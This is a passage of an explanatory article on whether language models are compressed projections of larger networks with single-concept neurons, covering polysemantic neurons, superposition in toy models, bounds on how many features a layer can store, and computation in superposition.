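# Are language models projections of larger models with single-concept neurons?

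## What does it mean to call a language model a projection of a larger one?

The projection hypothesis is the idea that a trained network, such as a language model, is a compressed version of a much wider network in which each neuron would stand for one concept and only a few neurons would be active at any moment. Nobody has observed this wider network. Researchers infer it from the fact that most neurons in real language models respond to several unrelated things. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs.

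### Neurons, weights and directions

A language model predicts how a text continues. It turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms step by step. The layers that matter most here compute many weighted sums of the numbers they receive and apply an activation function to each sum. A common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The multipliers in the sums are the model's *weights*. After training, they stay the same for every text. A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer's output after the activation function. The values of all the neurons in a layer form its *activation vector*, which changes with each new word.

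Neither weights nor activations make much sense alone. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. Nobody can follow a line of code without knowing what its variables hold.

An activation vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of neuron 5 to one part of neuron 80. A single neuron is also a direction. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Most work on the projection hypothesis assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each feature has a direction and that how far the activation vector extends along that direction gives the feature's strength. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths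 x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

Nothing so far requires a feature's direction to coincide with a neuron, but activation functions give a reason to expect it. An activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from other directions in the space, and a feature with its own neuron passes through the function without interference from other features. This reason doesn't apply to word embeddings, because rotating all of them and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights would give exactly the same model in different coordinates.

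### Why polysemantic neurons get in the way

A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one concept, and researchers have found many of them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and described ones that detect curves, dog heads and cars. Because these neurons have clear meanings, the weights between them do too. The car neuron has strong connections to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part, so those weights can be read as a rough description of a car.

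The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. It is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property. The images they generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element.

It seems normal for a neuron in a language model to respond to more than one concept. One neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues (2020), as summarised in the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found that the neurons they examined in another small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In blinded tests by Elhage and colleagues, a person could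 quickly find a clear explanation for only 35 per cent of the neurons in ordinary transformers, the standard architecture for language models.

A weight between two polysemantic neurons has no single interpretation. Olah and colleagues point out that if each neuron has five meanings, the weight represents 25 connections at once. Studying the activation space as a whole doesn't solve the problem, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An interpreter therefore needs parts that can be understood one at a time, which polysemantic neurons can't be.

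### The hypothesis in its authors' words

A language model may represent separate concepts but have too few neurons to give each concept its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, showed that small networks can learn to do this on artificial data. The paper also, more boldly, proposed that networks in general are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

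The larger network would represent the same features with one neuron each. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active on any one input. The noise is interference, the false signal that one active feature causes in the readout of another because their directions overlap. The paper does not claim to have shown this for language models, and says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

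In a 2024 interview, Chris Olah, who worked on both the 2020 and the 2022 papers, said that neural networks "may be shadows of much larger sparser neural networks" and that "what we see are these projections" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He called the hypothetical larger network the "upstairs model". Its neurons would rarely be active, would be sparsely connected, and would each have a clear meaning. Olah presented this as the strongest version of the superposition hypothesis and concluded that researchers need to "find the original object".

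A *projection* here is a linear map from many dimensions to fewer. A shadow on a wall, for example, is a projection from three dimensions to two. The larger model's neurons are the original dimensions, and the projection maps them to the smaller number of activations that researchers can observe.

The larger model is hypothetical, which distinguishes projection from distillation, where engineers train a small network to imitate a large one, and from pruning, where they delete weights from an existing network. The projection hypothesis is about networks that developers trained at their final size, without using a larger one. Olah conjectures in the interview that such a network could become a compressed copy because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, implicitly searches among very sparse networks for one that will fit into the available dimensions. Since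 there is no actual larger network to compare with, researchers have to infer its properties from the small network or study toy networks whose features they chose themselves.

### Three neurons mapped onto two

Suppose that the larger model has three neurons, one for French text, one for baseball and one for computer code, and that the observed model has room for only two numbers. Give each concept a direction of length one in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. One way to do so puts French at (0.5, 0.87), baseball at (−1, 0) and code at (0.5, −0.87). Elhage and colleagues write such a projection as h = Wx, where x lists the values of the larger model's neurons, h lists the observed values, and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one concept. In this case:

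h₁ = 0.5 × French − 1 × baseball + 0.5 × code

h₂ = 0.87 × French + 0 × baseball − 0.87 × code

| Active concepts | Neurons of the larger model | Observed neuron 1 | Observed neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Baseball | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Code | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| French and code | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The two observed values are neurons only in a loose sense, because they have not yet passed through an activation function. This is why some are negative.

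Observed neuron 1 responds equally to French and to computer code, so it is polysemantic, even though each neuron in the larger model represents a single concept. As long as only one concept is active at a time, the pair of observed values still identifies the concept and its strength exactly. For example, French at strength 0.4 gives (0.2, 0.35).

The last two rows of the table show that different inputs can produce the same values, so no rule can undo this projection for every input. French and code together produce (1, 0), as would baseball at a strength of minus one, and all three concepts together produce the same values as none at all. The projection is usable only if the concepts rarely occur together. Triangles also appear among the arrangements of features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, so this arrangement is not contrived.

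### From word senses to whole networks

The idea began with word embeddings, which give a word like "tie" a single vector even though it can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had if someone had labelled each occurrence in the corpus with its sense. Under the paper's mathematical model of how text arises, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so a sense that accounts for three quarters of them gets a weight of 0.75.

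Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial ambiguous words, which they made by replacing both words in a random pair with one new token. They then compared the token's trained vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, a widely used embedding method, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 with ten such pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means directions at right angles). They also searched for a shared set of directions that could approximately reconstruct every word's vector, using only a few directions for each word. They found about 2000 of these "discourse atoms", each of which corresponds to a topic such as clothing. The search method, sparse coding, is closely related to the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to look for the larger model's neurons. But the result is only about how word vectors store meanings, and doesn't show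 whether a network can compute with what it stores this way.

*Zoom In*, which introduced the Circuits project in 2020, describes a mixture of this kind inside InceptionV1, a trained vision model. One layer contains the clean car neuron, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a pure car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture can hardly be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. They hoped researchers could resolve polysemantic neurons by "unfolding" a network into pure features, which is the projection idea in reverse. Their evidence came from one circuit in one vision model.

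In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues extended the idea of compression to a whole layer. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they described superposition as a strategy "to simulate a much larger layer". They also distinguished polysemanticity, the observation that neurons respond to several features, from superposition, a hypothesis that would explain it. They wrote that researchers treated this hypothesis as the default because it "seems intuitively more compelling than other explanations", and that there was little evidence for it.

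*Toy Models of Superposition* followed in September and extended the idea from layers to networks. This was a large step because a network that simulates a larger one has to perform the larger network's computations, while a small layer could hold a larger layer's values without performing any of its computations.

### What makes something a feature

This all depends on what "feature" means, and the word has proved hard to define. In 2020 Olah and colleagues used it broadly, for any function that assigns a number to the input. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues argued that this was too broad, because it includes "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features, along with "cat" and "car", which look like features. They also considered defining features as properties that people understand. But a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that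 chemists don't have a concept for yet, and it would be odd to say that this isn't a feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" loosely defines a feature as a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. By this definition, saying that a small network stores the feature "French" in superposition implies that some larger network would have a neuron for French.

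*Toy Models of Superposition* calls its definition of a feature slightly circular. The definition works for curves, because curve detectors appear in many vision models above a certain size. Much more often, a concept shows up only in polysemantic neurons, and there is no larger network to inspect. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the definition is unhelpful in these cases.

The footnote's definition also poses a difficulty for the projection hypothesis. Under it, each feature gets a neuron at some network size, but there may be no single size at which every feature has one. Elhage and colleagues think that arbitrarily large trained networks can still keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, and they often imagine an infinite supply of features of ever smaller importance. The upstairs model needs a neuron for every feature of the observed network at once, so training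 bigger networks might never produce it. A French neuron in a bigger network would be good evidence that French is a feature, but rather weak evidence that an upstairs model exists.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The projection hypothesis bundles together four claims that can come apart, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the rest.

The *storage claim* is that the observed model's activations hold the values of the larger model's neurons in overlapping directions. Polysemantic neurons do not establish this. If a layer has two neurons and two features, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and there are still as many neurons as features. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that a code in which every neuron helps represent every feature may have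 no more features than dimensions. The storage claim would be doubtful if researchers found a set of perpendicular directions, no more numerous than the neurons, that accounted for everything a layer represents.

The *computation claim* adds to this account of storage that the observed model's weights also approximately carry out the larger model's computation. Storage could work this way even if the computation claim were false. Elhage and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from neuroscience that a brain area computes with a sparse code and compresses the result only to send it along a limited number of nerve fibres. If language models worked similarly, superposition would serve only to transmit features, and the model would compute on them once they no longer overlapped. The computation claim would also be false if interference built up from layer to layer until the small network's output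 no longer approximated the larger one's.

The *unit claim* is that each stored item is a single concept with one direction and one strength. In his interview, Olah described a case that would contradict this, in which a car neuron's values between one and two meant one thing and its values between three and four meant something else entirely. A concept structured like a circle would pose a different problem, because a position on a circle takes two coordinates and a single strength cannot express it. Olah mentioned research on such multidimensional features and regarded them as still linear. That may be right, but a linear representation in several dimensions does not amount to one concept per neuron.

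The last claim is the *uniqueness claim*, that there is one definite larger model behind a given network. Olah assumes this when he talks of finding "the original object", but linear algebra alone does not establish it. Arora and colleagues faced this problem with a single word, because infinitely many combinations of sense vectors add up to the vector for "tie". To pick one, they required each word to use only a few atoms and all words to share a stock of atoms much smaller than the vocabulary, and they chose both numbers in advance. The same problem could arise for a whole network. If two runs of a method produced larger models with different concepts, and both accounted equally well for what the network does, then the larger model would be one description among many, and the finding that it contains a neuron for French would partly reflect the method used.

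## How can a layer store more concepts than it has neurons?

The storage claim requires a layer to hold more feature values than it has dimensions and return them in usable form. In the example of French, baseball and code, two dimensions held three features, but this worked reliably only when one concept was active at a time. A layer with thousands of dimensions can do much better, though how much depends on how many features are active at once and what kind of calculation reads them back.

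### Overlap and interference

Suppose that the larger model has d neurons and the observed layer has m dimensions, where d is greater than m. As before, the projection is h = Wx, and wᵢ, column i of W, is the direction of feature i. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of wᵢ and h, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If every direction has length one, the result is

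wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the correct value, and the sum is the interference. Each active feature j adds its own strength times the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. Perpendicular directions would cause no interference, but m dimensions have room for only m of them.

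In the triangle of French, baseball and code, the overlap between any two concepts is −0.5. French alone at full strength therefore gives a readout of 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU replaces the negative readouts with zero, so all three values are correct. If French and code are both at full strength, the readouts are 0.5 for each of them and −1 for baseball. The ReLU changes baseball's readout to zero but leaves French and code at half their true strength.

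We can still recover the true strengths in this case by subtracting the lowest of the three readouts from each of them and multiplying the results by two thirds, which gives 1 for French, 0 for baseball and 1 for code. This rule works whenever at least one of the three concepts is absent, but it requires comparing the readouts, which a ReLU can't do because it acts on each one separately.

High-dimensional spaces help because most pairs of directions in them are nearly perpendicular. We can pick a random direction in m dimensions by tossing a coin to set each coordinate to +1/√m or −1/√m. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m, and most of them cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, or about 0.03 in a thousand dimensions.

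Large overlaps between random directions are very rare. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound on the chance that two random directions in m dimensions have an overlap, positive or negative, larger than μ in size. That chance is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). It shrinks exponentially with m, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of directions, so about e^(mμ²/4) directions can fit with no overlap larger than μ. For μ = 0.2, that is about 22,000 directions in 1000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2000.

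However d directions are arranged in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), which is known as the Welch bound. The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. For 22,000 directions in 1000 dimensions, it is about 0.03.

Small overlaps can still add up. If five features are fully active and each has an overlap of 0.2 with a sixth, the sixth gets a readout of 1 even if it is absent. Storing features in overlapping directions therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

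### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = [1, −1], so h = x₁ − x₂. The two features point in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. Suppose each feature is active with probability 0.05, independently of the other, and an active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ReLU readout estimates the first feature as max(h, 0) and the second as max(−h, 0).

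| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | Correct |
| First only | 4.75% | x₁ | Correct |
| Second only | 4.75% | −x₂ | Correct |
| Both | 0.25% | x₁ − x₂ | Both too low, by the smaller of the two values |

The readout is wrong only when both features are active, which happens once in 400 inputs. Each feature's error is then the smaller of the two values, and the square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average. If p is the probability that a feature is active, here 0.05, the mean squared error of each feature is p²/6, or about 0.0004. The variance of each feature is p/3 − p²/4, or about 0.016. The error is 2.6 per cent of the variance, so the readout recovers about 97 per cent of it.

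A linear readout can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. The best one for the first feature is h/2 + 0.025. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, this readout gives 0.425. If only the second is active, at 0.8, it gives −0.375, though the first feature is zero. The squared correlation between h and either feature is exactly one half, so no linear readout can recover more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

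In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same example with features that are either on or off. The ReLU readout then recovers a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), about 95 per cent at p = 0.05, while a linear readout can again recover at most half. Researchers often look for a concept in a network by fitting a linear readout, called a linear probe. Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that a poor score from such a probe doesn't show that the concept is missing.

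### The toy model

The antipodal pair was chosen by hand. Elhage and colleagues wanted to see whether training would produce such arrangements, and built a small network that compresses a list of artificial feature values and then tries to reconstruct it. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers compared two versions of the network:

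Linear: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by W compresses the features. Multiplying by its transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of the result with every feature direction, so the network reads features with the same directions in which it stores them. The bias b adds a constant to each readout. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and all training examples. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

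One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. The linear network always kept the five most important features, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the most important ones followed at higher sparsity. The results were similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

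Representing an extra feature lowers a linear network's loss, but the resulting interference raises it even when only one feature is active, because nothing removes the false readouts. Elhage and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of linear networks which shows that the increase always outweighs the reduction once the features outnumber the dimensions. For the ReLU network, they split the expected loss by how many features are active in the input. When features are very sparse, almost all of the loss that matters comes from inputs with a single active feature. On those inputs, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU removes it, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well. Training then has to spread the feature directions out, much as repulsion spreads electrons over a sphere.

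### Ignoring, sharing or dedicating a dimension

The toy model can leave out a feature, store it in a shared dimension, or give it a dimension of its own. To study how the outcome changes between these three, Elhage and colleagues used models with two features and one dimension. They varied how often the features were active and the second feature's importance, from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and trained ten networks at each setting. The outcome changed abruptly from one region of settings to another.

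We can see why from the losses for the antipodal pair. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Ignoring the second feature, which means always guessing its average, gives I(p/3 − p²/4), and ignoring the first gives p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05, sharing has the lowest loss even if one feature is 37 times as important as the other. At p = 0.5, it has the lowest loss only if neither feature is more than 1.5 times as important as the other, and above p = 4/7 it never does. Each loss changes smoothly, but the best solution switches abruptly where the two lowest losses cross. Trained networks can also adjust the bias and the lengths of the directions, so their boundaries differ somewhat from these.

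If both features are important and often active, their directions can also end up identical, so that the network stores only their sum. For this outcome, Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, which calculates the loss exactly for a network without a bias.

Sharing also comes in degrees. Elhage and colleagues define the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives as

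Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum this time includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. In an antipodal pair each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two directions further away. The squares add up to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension.

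| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |

All four arrangements appeared when the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The fractions clustered at the values in the table and at 3/8, which belongs to a shape with eight corners in three dimensions. A network with 30 dimensions can hold many of these small shapes, each in its own dimensions and perpendicular to the rest, so a feature interferes with only a few others. The pentagon is the only arrangement in the table with positive overlaps, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove. Networks that used it had a slightly negative bias, and slightly longer directions to make up for the strength the bias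 takes away.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model, and they were probably right. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), which uses a quadratic function instead of the ReLU, tends to put features into one large shared block, while the ReLU model forms small shapes. In both models, features can take up fractions of a dimension, and these fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

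The toy model described so far has no real neurons in its middle layer, because the compressed values don't pass through an activation function. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Neurons were monosemantic when features were dense, but polysemantic neurons appeared when features were sparser, and at some settings a single network had both kinds. This matches what researchers see in trained networks, but the experiment is weak because the middle ReLU does nothing useful in this task. When it can, training finds weights that keep the neurons in the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect.

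### How much width do the features need?

The toy model shows what training does with a few features and one particular readout. For a language model, which may have millions of features, the main question is how the required width m grows with the number of features d and the number k active at once.

The question has a meaningful answer only if we restrict how the features are read. A single number with unlimited decimal places could encode a whole library in its digits, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how much a layer can store. Mathematicians therefore fix a class of decoders, the procedures allowed for turning h back into x, and ask how wide the layer must be for each class.

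The most powerful practical decoders come from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries when most entries are zero. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others showed that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to recover every list of d values with at most k active entries, exactly and without knowing beforehand which ones are active. The directions have to be suitable, but random ones usually are. The decoder picks the feature list with the smallest total strength among all those that would have produced the observed h, which requires solving a new optimisation problem for each input.

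A neuron in the next layer can't run such a search, because it only computes one weighted sum of h and applies an activation function to it. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish two ideas that researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation means that the layer stores features as h = Wx, and linear accessibility means that a fixed weighted sum for each feature reads it back. They then ask how wide the layer must be for linear accessibility to hold with every readout within ε of the true value, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

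The upper bound follows from the earlier calculation. In the worst case, all k interference terms have the same sign, so each overlap must be smaller than ε/k. For a fixed ε, random directions have overlaps that small once m is of order k² log d. The required width m therefore still grows only logarithmically with the number of stored features d, but quadratically with the number active at once, k.

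The lower bound was harder to prove. Garg and colleagues showed that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) for any choice of storage and readout directions, even if each feature is read along a different direction from the one that stores it. This nearly matches the upper bound. They also constructed a case in which all the storage directions are nearly parallel and the readouts still work, because each readout direction is nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features. "The direction of a feature" can therefore be ambiguous, because it could mean the storage direction or the readout direction.

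Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't change the lower bound. If the output of the ReLU separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, then so does a threshold on the weighted sum. In the two-feature example, the ReLU raised the recovered variance from a half to 97 per cent, but that score was an average, and the one case the ReLU got wrong was rare. The lower bound applies to readouts that are right for every combination of features, including the rare ones.

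A guarantee for typical inputs requires far fewer dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features with randomly chosen directions and allows a small probability δ of failure. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √k rather than k. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) is enough. For 20 active features out of a million, a tolerance ε of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is about 3100 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination of 20 features, needs about 103,000 by the same kind of estimate.

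Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same gap for the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Their features are either on or off, and the readout only has to identify the active ones. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions and every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an absent feature gets a readout of at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7, so a threshold between these values always works. With four, both limits are 4/7 and the guarantee fails, but the paper shows an input with six active features that the same network reads correctly. More generally, for directions spread this evenly, the readout is guaranteed to work on every input with up to about √m active features, while random inputs allow up to the order of m/log d.

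| Decoder | What it guarantees | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation (compressed sensing) | Exact recovery of every combination | k log(d/k) |
| One linear readout per feature (Garg and colleagues) | Small error on every combination | Between (k²/log k) log(d/k) and k² log d |
| One linear readout per feature (Vompa) | Small error on a given combination, with high probability | k log d |
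| Linear readout with bias and ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Correct active set on random inputs, with high probability | k log d |

A language model has to do well on the text it actually receives, so the guarantees for typical inputs seem more relevant. Worst cases still matter if someone searches for them. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to do the most damage. Language models may also use better decoders than a single readout. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative decoding over several layers, though it doesn't show that trained models do so. Vompa infers from it that transformers could store features more densely than any one-step linear method can detect.

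### Features that occur together

Most of these results assume that features are active independently of each other, but concepts in real text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than others to mention December.

Elhage and colleagues tested features with simple correlations in the toy model. Features that were often active together tended to get perpendicular directions, which makes sense because interference between them would otherwise often do damage. If there was no room for that, they ended up side by side. Features that were never active together tended to get opposite directions. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs, and the two features in each pair were always active together. When the pairs were rarely active, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the pairs became active more often, partners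 merged until each pair had a single direction, which stored the sum of the two features but lost their difference. This is a problem for the unit claim, since somebody who found the merged direction could easily take it for one concept.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaces the artificial features with words. The researchers took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and cut the text into chunks. Each word became a feature with the value 1 if it appeared in a chunk and 0 if it didn't. They then trained the same kind of ReLU network to compress and reconstruct each chunk's list of values. Since the features were known words, they could check how the network represented each one.

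They found that interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, a chunk that contains "December" raises the readout of "Christmas", and the chunk often does contain both words. When the evidence is too weak, the bias and the ReLU remove the false signal. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network recovered more than half of the variance in ordinary text, but almost none when the word was the only one in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the test chunks that contained it.

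This kind of storage also needs less total weight. Giving each of d features its own direction of length one takes a total squared weight of about d, while keeping only the m main patterns in which words vary together takes m. Many developers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution with the smaller total. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months often appear in the same text. A purely linear readout recovered 98 per cent of the months' variance even though no two months were perpendicular.

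The limit of one half for linear readouts in the two-feature example depends on the features being independent. Even in the word network, though, most words could not be recovered linearly. In a version with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed the test for linear recovery, and another 4073 were recoverable only with a nonlinear readout. The test's threshold was lenient, and the network is far simpler than a language model.

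These results complicate the storage claim. In the larger model, the value of the "Beatles" neuron would not depend on the other neurons. The word network partly predicts that value from the context, so a good reconstruction score does not prove that it stored the value separately. The difference matters for unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". A prediction based on what usually appears with "Christmas" would be wrong there, so the network would need a separately stored value.

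### From toy models to language models

The theory shows that a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, and that doing so sometimes gives the lowest error when the features are sparse. It doesn't show that language models store features this way. The researchers made the toy networks' features sparse and trained the networks to recover every feature. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, and nobody has the list of its features needed to work out how sparse they are.

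Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. They can also result from rotated feature directions, as the earlier two-neuron example showed, or from chance in training. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks that had at least as many dimensions as features. Every feature could have had its own neuron, but random starting weights sometimes placed several features on the same neuron, and training didn't separate them.

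## Can a small network carry out the computation of a larger one?

A layer of the observed model could store the values of the larger model's neurons without the observed model carrying out the larger model's computation. Suppose one layer of the larger model turns its neuron values x into new values ReLU(Vx + c), where V contains the connections between its neurons and c their biases. The observed model has only the compressed values Wx. If it carries out the larger model's computation, its weights turn Wx into approximately the compressed form of ReLU(Vx + c).

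The larger model applies d ReLUs, one for each neuron, but the observed layer has only m. The toy networks that recovered stored features didn't have this problem because their readout had a ReLU for every feature. A language model can't clean up its features this way between layers, since the layer that did so would have to be as wide as the larger model.

Interference can also build up across layers. A false signal of 0.01 that grows by half at every layer reaches 0.58 after ten layers, more than half the signal of a fully active feature. A small network could therefore imitate one layer of a larger model quite well but fail over ten layers.

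### Absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested a single step by training a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 hidden neurons were enough for only 20 of its 100 features if each had its own pair. The uncompressed inputs and outputs stood for two layers of the larger model, and the hidden layer stood for the observed model. Active features had values between −1 and 1, and each feature was 20 per cent less important than the one before.

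As in the storage experiments, once the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons among them. This let it represent more features than it had neurons and still usefully approximate their absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would look monosemantic and their weaker ones would look mixed. Researchers have described the same pattern in language models.

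We can't tell from the experiment how much extra computation the sharing provides. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses of sparse and dense networks aren't comparable. The 20 most important features also account for almost 99 per cent of the total importance, which leaves little to gain from the other 80. And the output layer had a bias and a ReLU for each of the 100 features, so the 40 hidden neurons didn't do all the nonlinear computation.

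The researchers worked out how one network with only a little sharing worked. A neuron that treats two features a and b alike might have input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. Some neurons were lopsided, with input weights such as 2 and −½ and output weights such as ½ and 2. A neuron with these weights computes ReLU(2a − b/2). It gives the right output for a when a is positive and for b when b is negative, and other neurons handle the opposite signs. But an active a causes a large false signal in b's output, while an active b causes only a small one in a's.

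A second neuron removes the large error. It fires when a is positive and inhibits b's output so strongly that the total becomes negative, and the output ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The table uses an inhibition of 5a.

| Inputs | Shared neuron | Output for a | Output for b, no inhibition | Output for b, with inhibition | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
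| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

In the last row the network loses b altogether, so the arrangement works only if a and b are rarely active together.

### Computing every AND at once

In a deep network, features are already compressed when they reach a layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied this case with features that are either on (1) or off (0). Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, such as "in French" and "about baseball". The AND is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so computing every pair this way takes about d²/2 neurons for d features.

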